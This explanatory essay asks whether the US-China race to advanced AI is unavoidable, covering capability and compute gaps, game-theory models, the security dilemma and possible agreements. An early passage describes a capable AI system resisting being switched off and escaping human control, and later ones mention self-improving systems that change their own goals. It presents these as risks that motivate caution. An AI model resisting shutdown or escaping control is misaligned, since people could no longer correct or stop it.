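# Is the race to advanced AI unavoidable, and could shared danger support a US-China agreement?

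## Who is racing, and what "unavoidable" could mean

The race to advanced AI is a contest, among companies and between the United States and China, to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general models that exist at a given time. At the end of 2026 the leading examples are American, among them Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Superintelligence means something that nobody has yet built, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase in an American official text may refer to quite ordinary systems.)

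Racing is one kind of competition. Two companies race when each develops AI faster, or with less care, because it expects the other to do so. For example, a company is racing if it drops a month of safety tests because it fears a rival's launch, but not if it just cuts its prices to win customers.

Care matters because developers cannot reliably tell what an AI system will aim at in circumstances its training didn't cover. They train it on vast quantities of text and practice tasks, strengthening whatever scores well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Almost any aim gives a capable system some reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't achieve anything while it is off. Some researchers therefore fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. At worst this is an existential risk, meaning a risk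 of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Other researchers find such outcomes far-fetched, and nobody has a good way to measure the probability. If the danger is real, both countries share it, because a system that escaped an American company's control would threaten people in China as well as in the United States.

### Two races at once

Leads among AI companies are short. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

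More companies are competing in China than in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies' rankings also change quickly. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI had the world's third most capable model in July and the ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

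The second race is between the two governments, which want the prosperity, military strength and influence they expect AI to bring. They mostly leave it to companies to build AI. The governments fund and regulate development and limit what the other side can obtain, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips.

People often treat these two races as one. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so a leading American company's closest competitor is usually another American company. A US law could bind both companies, but it could not bind China's Moonshot in the same way. When an American executive says that the company must hurry because of China, the company may actually be racing another American company.

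### How far behind China is

Analysts measure the gap in two ways, and the results seem to conflict.

One way to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones is to compare the release dates of a strong Chinese model and the first American model that performed about as well. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. That calculation appears to stop with models from December 2025. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has newer figures. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025,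 which is a gap of about six months.

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. It gives each task a difficulty score and each model an ability score, chosen so that the difference between them predicts the model's odds of solving the task. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points of ability than another has ten times the odds of solving the same task. The method lets testers compare models that were not all given the same tests.

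The gap is somewhat shorter for cyber tasks alone. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a July analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and run. It found that they performed like frontier models from four to seven months earlier that were closed, meaning they stay on their developer's servers. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models. The institute used 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was slightly larger on longer exercises.

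The most recent estimate dates from late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also mentions a projection that the gap might reach nine months with tighter chip rules and stronger defenses against copying.

The other way is to compare scores, and by that measure China seems to have almost caught up. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on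 which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of test. Less than two months after Bloomberg's report, Tom's Hardware reported a 28% gap on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. New releases and a change in that index's method explain some of the difference between the two reports, but probably not all of it. The same model can also look level on one test and far behind on another. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Easy tests hide such gaps because strong models all score near the top. The lag in months is a better guide,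 and for general capability in 2026 it is roughly six to eight months.

But the figure covers only models that companies have released, and a company may be holding back something stronger. It also doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would progress if American ones stopped. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese companies deny this. If the accusation is true, China's speed depends partly on America's, and Chinese developers would need more than seven months to close a seven-month lead if American developers stopped, because they would have nobody left to copy.

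### Who holds the compute

The American lead is far larger in compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of October 2026, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI separately counts compute by owner instead of location. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%.

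Smuggling makes China's share of the world's compute uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. The smuggling estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centers abroad.

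China's domestic chips do not yet make up the shortfall. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that a lack of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its plentiful electricity and engineers cannot compensate for this during any slowdown Americans are likely to consider.

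### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls advanced AI unavoidable may be making any of three claims.

1. Somebody will build the technology whatever anyone does.
2. No single actor can prevent it.
3. No group of actors can prevent it.

The first is a claim about fate, and very few people would defend it. Frontier AI needs enormous data centers and thousands of skilled staff, and it would not get built if everyone involved stopped work. On the third, more modest claim, everyone together could refrain, but no real coalition could bring this about, perhaps because too many outsiders would carry on or because members could cheat undetected.

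Most of the trouble comes from confusing the second claim with the third. Suppose that five companies can each build a dangerous system, and that each would finish within three months of the next. If the leader withdraws, the system arrives at most three months later. If one of the others withdraws, the date does not change. So the second claim is true of every company, and each can truthfully say "if we don't, they will". But the third claim is false, because no one builds the system if all five withdraw.

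The measurements above are good evidence for the second claim. Judging by recent performance, losing one leading company would delay the frontier by a few months, and losing the whole United States would delay it by perhaps seven months or somewhat more. The measurements are much weaker evidence for the third claim, which depends on how many parties would have to agree and whether they would keep their word. The United States and China have together received about 82% of recent AI compute, so their governments would be a large part of any group that had to agree. China's dozens of developers, and the open-weight models already on other people's computers, make an agreement harder.

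Whether superintelligence is unavoidable also depends on the time frame. Two governments might be able to delay it for ten years even if nobody could prevent it for a century. And even if someone will eventually build it, a race may still be avoidable, because they might build it slowly and carefully.

### Two games

Game theory can describe when racing is in a player's interest. A player's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a best reply to everything the other player might do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. This outcome is stable because neither player gains by changing course alone, but it can still be bad for everybody.

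In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. The first number in each cell of the table is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
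| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China in reverse. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

The trust dilemma, usually called the stag hunt in textbooks, differs only in that each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, so the 3 and the 4 swap places.

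| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best by matching the other, whether that means racing or holding back. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one half. If being the only one to hold back were a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed seven eighths. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice, because racing is worth one point more at every value of *p*.

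So a good deal turns on how much a country gains by racing against a rival that has held back. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, will write a 4 in that cell. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of what it has built will write a 3, or something much lower. (Formal models of the AI race replace these made-up numbers with explicit assumptions about speed and safety.)

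An agreement could also make mutual restraint stable in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country that races while its partner holds back reliably loses 2 points, for example through sanctions. Its payoff from racing falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. This only works if the partner can detect the racing, which is why so much of the debate concerns verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement.

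### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of something neither table explains, which is why two countries that want only to be safe would come to expect the worst of each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he observed that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. When another state responds in kind, the first takes the response as proof of hostility, and both end up more heavily armed but no more secure, even if neither wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and mildest when defense is easier and the weapons can be told apart.

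AI looks bad on the second count, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its owner is running. The same figures can also alarm both sides. An official in Washington may see a six-month gap as a lead about to vanish, while one in Beijing may see that 72% of compute is in American hands and conclude that China cannot slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

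### What the two countries could agree to

The claim that no group can stop the race is also a claim about some particular agreement, and agreements vary a great deal in what they ask. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

1. Talks. Officials meet and explain their worries. Neither side gives anything up, so there is nothing to check.
2. An incident channel. Each side undertakes to warn the other of a dangerous event, such as an AI system spreading across computer networks. This is cheap, though a government could still hide an embarrassing accident.
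3. Shared testing. Experts from both countries settle on tests for dangerous abilities and exchange methods or results, which means revealing something about their own models.
4. Banned uses. The parties rule out certain applications, for instance letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and stay free to develop what they like. Compliance is hard to see from outside, since the forbidden part may be a piece of software.
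5. Limits on development. The parties cap the size of training runs in FLOP, for example, or forbid certain kinds of training. Each now needs to know what is going on inside the other's data centers.
6. A pause. The parties halt work on making frontier AI more capable, while safety research and the use of existing systems may continue. The great fear here is breakout, a party's secret or sudden resumption of forbidden development. How much a country risks by signing depends on its response window, the time it has to act on a rival's breakout before the breakout succeeds.

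## The case that competition makes advanced AI unavoidable

Many people doubt that any agreement asking for real restraint, such as a cap on training runs or a pause, could last. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whoever leads in AI gains a great economic and military advantage.
2. Rivals will not stop of their own accord.
3. Nobody can enforce a promise to stop.
4. Knowledge spreads and costs fall, so newcomers replace any developer that leaves.

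People who think competition makes advanced AI unavoidable argue that somebody will build ever more capable AI, so a country or company that abstains only falls behind. In their view, the potential rewards give everyone a motive to race. Stopping alone achieves nothing if rivals continue, and a joint promise to stop won't work if nobody can enforce it. Today's few frontier developers might still agree to stop, but newcomers would soon overtake them.

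The argument depends most on the premise about enforcement. Even if the prize is huge, rivals are determined and newcomers are on their way, most governments would have good reason to sign an agreement if they could reliably catch and punish anyone who broke it. None would fall behind by keeping its word, and they could police the newcomers too, though a government that was sure of winning might still refuse. Without the premise about enforcement, the other three are mostly reasons to want an agreement.

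### How large the prize is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his widely read *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks it might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. If AI systems began rapidly improving their own successors, which he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

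President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

This premise is hard to reconcile with the one about spreading knowledge. If followers catch up in about seven months, a lead can bring lasting dominance only if something extraordinary happens during that time. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts this should expect a lead to bring profits and some military edge, but probably not a decisive advantage.

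Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reject the idea that AI is a winner-takes-all contest. They point out that one country's use of a model doesn't prevent others from using it, and that anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. This is a good point about commerce, where both countries can get richer at once, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because a military capability gives one side an advantage only if the other lacks it.

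### "If we stop, China will not"

American officials usually make the national form of the argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had made the same objection to regulation (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, Cameron Stanley, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2026) argued that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American ban on superintelligence would give China an advantage without removing the danger.

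All four statements are about a country that restrains itself alone. They support the claim that no single country can prevent advanced AI, which is much easier to defend than the claim that no group of countries can. Johnson rejected an international regulator, but he also told Reuters he was sure Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another", which suggests that he does not consider Chinese promises worthless.

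A similar gap appears in the best-known reply to the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the statement in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) counted more than 800 signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, answered that a ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote him in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and read this as an objection to a ban by one country.

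Pethokoukis still thinks the rivalry should shape American policy, as he argued in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026). But he also seems open to talks with China. In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, he wrote that America should already be discussing with China what happens the day after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like general abilities, arrives.

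His evidence that China would carry on came from Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In a speech in Hangzhou, Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" (translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*) or "appears to be a certainty" (translated in ChinaTalk, 2025), and that superintelligence would follow. He described three stages, in which AI learns from humans, then acts on their behalf, then improves itself until it surpasses them. He said Alibaba would spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and more after that.

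The speech is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence about how China would respond to restraint. Roussel and colleagues place Wu's announcement shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence, but he spoke on September 24, four weeks before the statement, so he can't have been reacting to it. He also doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and ChinaTalk called the speech a remarkable departure from the cautious way Chinese technology companies had talked about AI.

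A more direct response came a year later, when several American executives called for a slowdown. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't. The experts said both camps wanted to contain China. If Chinese leaders agree, an American appeal for restraint will do little to persuade them. But the same experts asked for more coordination between the major economies.

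Nobody has observed how China behaves when the United States holds back. Both countries are racing today, and a country whose rival is racing would race too, whether it was in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Chinese investment in AI therefore can't show which dilemma the two countries are in.

### The company form

Among companies, the pressure comes from customers, investors and staff. A business can often switch to another company's model with a small change to its software, so a developer that holds a model back for three months may lose sales to whoever releases first. Lower sales make it harder to raise money for chips. With fewer chips, the developer's next model is worse, and ambitious researchers leave for companies with more compute. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* applies this reasoning to government reviews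 of new models, warning that 90 days can be "a meaningful competitive gap". That is plausible, because most companies have held the lead only briefly.

People who leave a company can also become its competitors, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown but said voluntary action by a single company would not be enough, according to The Straits Times.

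Some of the people who most firmly reject a national slowdown think companies are free to slow down whenever they like. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability, so caution is in its interest. Johnson likewise said companies should slow down if they want to.

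It's hard to hold both positions. If every leading American company took this advice, the country would slow down just as it would under a moratorium, and Johnson believes a moratorium would make it lose its lead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that Sacks puts that lead at only six to nine months. Perhaps both men expect few companies to take the advice, in which case they agree with Amodei about the incentives. Liability does counter those incentives, but only for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford to pay for, so it does little to prevent a catastrophe that no company would survive.

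### Why a promise might not hold

Aschenbrenner argues that if the US and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to fear it and consider a treaty, they would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. The hope of a treaty therefore "seems fanciful" to him, and he also thinks either country could break out of one too easily.

He compares this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons. A country that cheated by building more would have gained little, because the other side could still retaliate. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be far less stable, since the first country to rebuild a few would dominate everyone else. Situational Awareness argues that an agreement to halt AI development would be unstable in the same way.

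The more a country could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. Let *G* be what a country gains by cheating successfully, *L* what it loses if others catch it in time, and *d* the probability that they do. A country benefits on average from cheating when (1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*, or equivalently when *d* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to remove the average benefit. If the gain is 19 times the loss, the chance must be at least 95%.

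So a decisive advantage would make enforcement much harder, though not impossible. The difficulty depends on the chance of detection, which Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate. A country also gains less from cheating if it may lose control of what it builds. The same risk weakens his point about what governments would have to believe. A government that takes superintelligence seriously has more to hope for from winning but also more to fear from losing control, and he doesn't show that the hope would outweigh the fear.

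The Soviet Union ignored a treaty banning biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them, as an earlier AEI article notes in arguing against a proposed pause. That should worry anyone who would accept a bare promise from a rival government. But the treaty provided for no routine inspections, so its failure is a poor guide to how an agreement with inspections would fare.

### Newcomers and falling costs

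Even a well-enforced agreement among today's leaders might fail if others could soon do the same work. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that American controls on chip exports have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable". They argue that powerful AI takes skilled researchers and a great deal of compute, that China already has the researchers, and that the United States can't keep it short of compute forever. The leader also can't easily pull far ahead, because ten times as much compute brings much less than ten times the performance.

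They say that China will inevitably have very powerful AI, which is a weaker claim than that somebody must build superintelligence. They conclude that the United States should cooperate with China on the shared dangers while continuing to compete.

Followers also save money by learning from leaders. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a "second-mover advantage", in which Chinese companies build on American models and make them more efficient. This helps explain why Chinese open-weight models trail closed American ones by only a few months. But it is a fairly weak argument against an American pause, because followers would slow down too if they had no new models to copy.

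The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

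Those are prices for using a model, but a would-be developer also has to build one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that more efficient methods had halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would cost $10 billion to build today and that its cost halves every eight months. It would cost $1 billion after a little over two years, $100 million after about four and a half, and $10 million after about six and a half. A government enforcing a ban would at first have to watch a handful of giant companies, and eventually thousands of smaller organizations.

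So a ban weakens over time, especially quickly if its limit on compute is fixed. But in this example, the ban would still have kept a $100 million project from succeeding for several years. The halving time could also lengthen, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, which a pause would restrict. If the halving time doubled to 16 months, the fall to $10 million would take about 13 years.

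The argument from falling costs also applies more to followers than to pioneers, because each capability gets cheaper after someone has achieved it, while the largest projects have grown more expensive. Wu expects perhaps five or six "super AI cloud" platforms worldwide. If he is right, the companies able to reach the frontier first will be few enough for governments to find.

### Inventions whose time has come

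One version of the inevitability claim doesn't depend on rivalry. Technological determinists hold that an invention arrives once the knowledge it depends on is in place, no matter who is working at the time. Wu takes a somewhat similar view in the speech, basing confidence on technical progress and investment and never mentioning the United States.

The determinists' best evidence is simultaneous invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. AI has near misses of its own. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept most of its training method secret. Four months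 later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published how it had trained it. (DeepSeek at least knew that the thing was possible, so this wasn't fully independent.)

Cases like these show that a technology rarely depends on one person or one company. If Newton had died young, we would still have calculus, because Leibniz developed it independently. But the inventors on the list were free to carry on, so we can't infer from their successes what would have happened if governments had jointly tried to stop them. A list of inventions also leaves out the technologies that governments and scientists have held back. And unlike calculus, frontier AI requires data centers. Two teams may discover the same training method in the same month, but neither can use it at the frontier without a vast number of chips, which are fairly hard to hide.

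### What a short delay is worth

People who hold the inevitability view can grant much of this and still object that a short delay gains little and gives up some or all of the lead. If the United States alone paused for three months while China kept up its pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months. A one-year pause would leave the United States five months behind. Safety researchers would get a few more months on a problem that may take them many years, and then somebody else would build the system anyway.

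This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a pause that both countries keep, which would leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. Most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The same essay estimates that the safety rules campaigners are asking for would change America's position in the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. Even if this one writer's rough estimate is several times too low, such rules would affect America's position far less than a moratorium would.

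Some believers in the race still think a few months can be valuable. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States may need to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it can control what it is building. Researchers would then have the dangerous systems to study, so they might learn far more in those six months than they would in six months today.

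## The case that racing is a choice

Some writers think that a rival's determination to race, which the argument from competition takes as given, is partly created by governments and companies talking about it. When Americans tell one another that China will stop at nothing, they give China a reason to hurry, and China's hurry then seems to prove them right.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a loop that starts with American AI companies telling Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world for good. The companies say this to get government money and friendly regulation, but Chinese leaders hear it too. If they believe it, they have good reason to do whatever it takes to catch up. If they can't catch up, they have reason to stop the leader, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Either response then gives Washington more reason to hurry.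 Werner thinks AI is too powerful to let a rival get ahead, so she wants America to keep its lead. But she also wants other countries to have controlled access to the best models, so that they have less to fear from being behind.

Hostile talk can start a race in a trust dilemma, where both sides would prefer not to race but will if they doubt each other too much to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race anyway, so a change of tone makes no difference. Talk might also change what a government thinks is at stake, by persuading it that the winner takes everything.

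### When danger removes the motive

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that people assume they are in an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her simplest game, each of two players has ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten. That is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything both players have, which gives these average payoffs:

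| Even odds of catastrophe | Other side abstains | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You abstain** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now each player does best by copying the other, as in the trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a player gains by building alone only if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. Above 90%, a player does better to abstain even if the other builds. Between those two figures, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

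Grace made up the payoffs, and her players lose ten units whether they go extinct or merely lose to their rival. If extinction were ten times as bad as losing, building alone would stop being tempting at a risk of about 8% instead of 45%. But the 90% figure would stay the same, because a player who abstains while the other builds still faces the risk of extinction. So a modest risk can make mutual restraint stable without giving either side a reason to hold back alone.

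Grace also tried a more elaborate model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. The rival puts everything into speed, and an unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player may still do best to spend everything on safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe system built by the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace concludes only that the right speed isn't obvious.

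If the danger were great and everyone knew it, no treaty would be necessary. Grace points out that people don't need an agreement to avoid eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. But AI developers disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic have the least reason to wait.

### Who tells the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the US-China race a fiction in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and almost all the people promoting stronger versions of the race story are in the West. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that American companies are racing each other to AGI.

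Many of the people who describe AI development as a race with China gain from that story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, lists many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the US government for OpenAI and told intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

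The article also has some evidence that talk of a race affects China. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, during a conference in Shanghai. The plan's first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

That is one anecdote, though it fits Werner's account. The companies' motives are weaker evidence than they look, since a claim can be both profitable and true. China's ambition also came before the American talk, which may have strengthened it but didn't create it. Transformer traces American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

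### What China is trying to build

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though no outside observer seems sure what those percentages measure, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which retells a Foreign Policy article. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". In October 2026 Chinese leaders issued guidelines that expand AI Plus and seek faster breakthroughs in critical technologies, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a government preoccupied with adoption that it can monitor and steer.

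Spending also seems to support this reading. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's compute for one large project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

But a country short of chips would spend less on giant training runs even if it wanted superintelligence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers with so few chips and so little capital. Low spending therefore doesn't show whether a country doesn't want superintelligence or still lacks the means to pursue it. Like China, the United States hasn't pooled its compute in a government project. By that test neither government is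 racing to AGI, even though American companies plainly are.

Chinese companies' statements about AI have changed during 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. In November, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning of new risks to human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

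In early December several prominent Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, at a forum in Hong Kong. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. Gao did favor restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which are the systems that most worry people who fear loss of control.

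The claim that China is mainly after applications still describes the government's published plans fairly well, but it no longer describes the leading companies, and in China, as in the US, companies build the models. The government could restrain them if it wanted to, and if it has no interest in superintelligence, it would give up little by promising not to build it.

### Whether being first matters

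China's plans may also reflect a better theory of national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, more than by inventing it first or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, especially synthetic dyes. But the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mass production across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses used computers much more widely.

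These technologies took decades to spread, so inventing them seven months earlier would hardly have mattered. If AI is similar, a country gains little by racing while its rival holds back. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. If so, Beijing may have set the AI Plus targets to correct that weakness.

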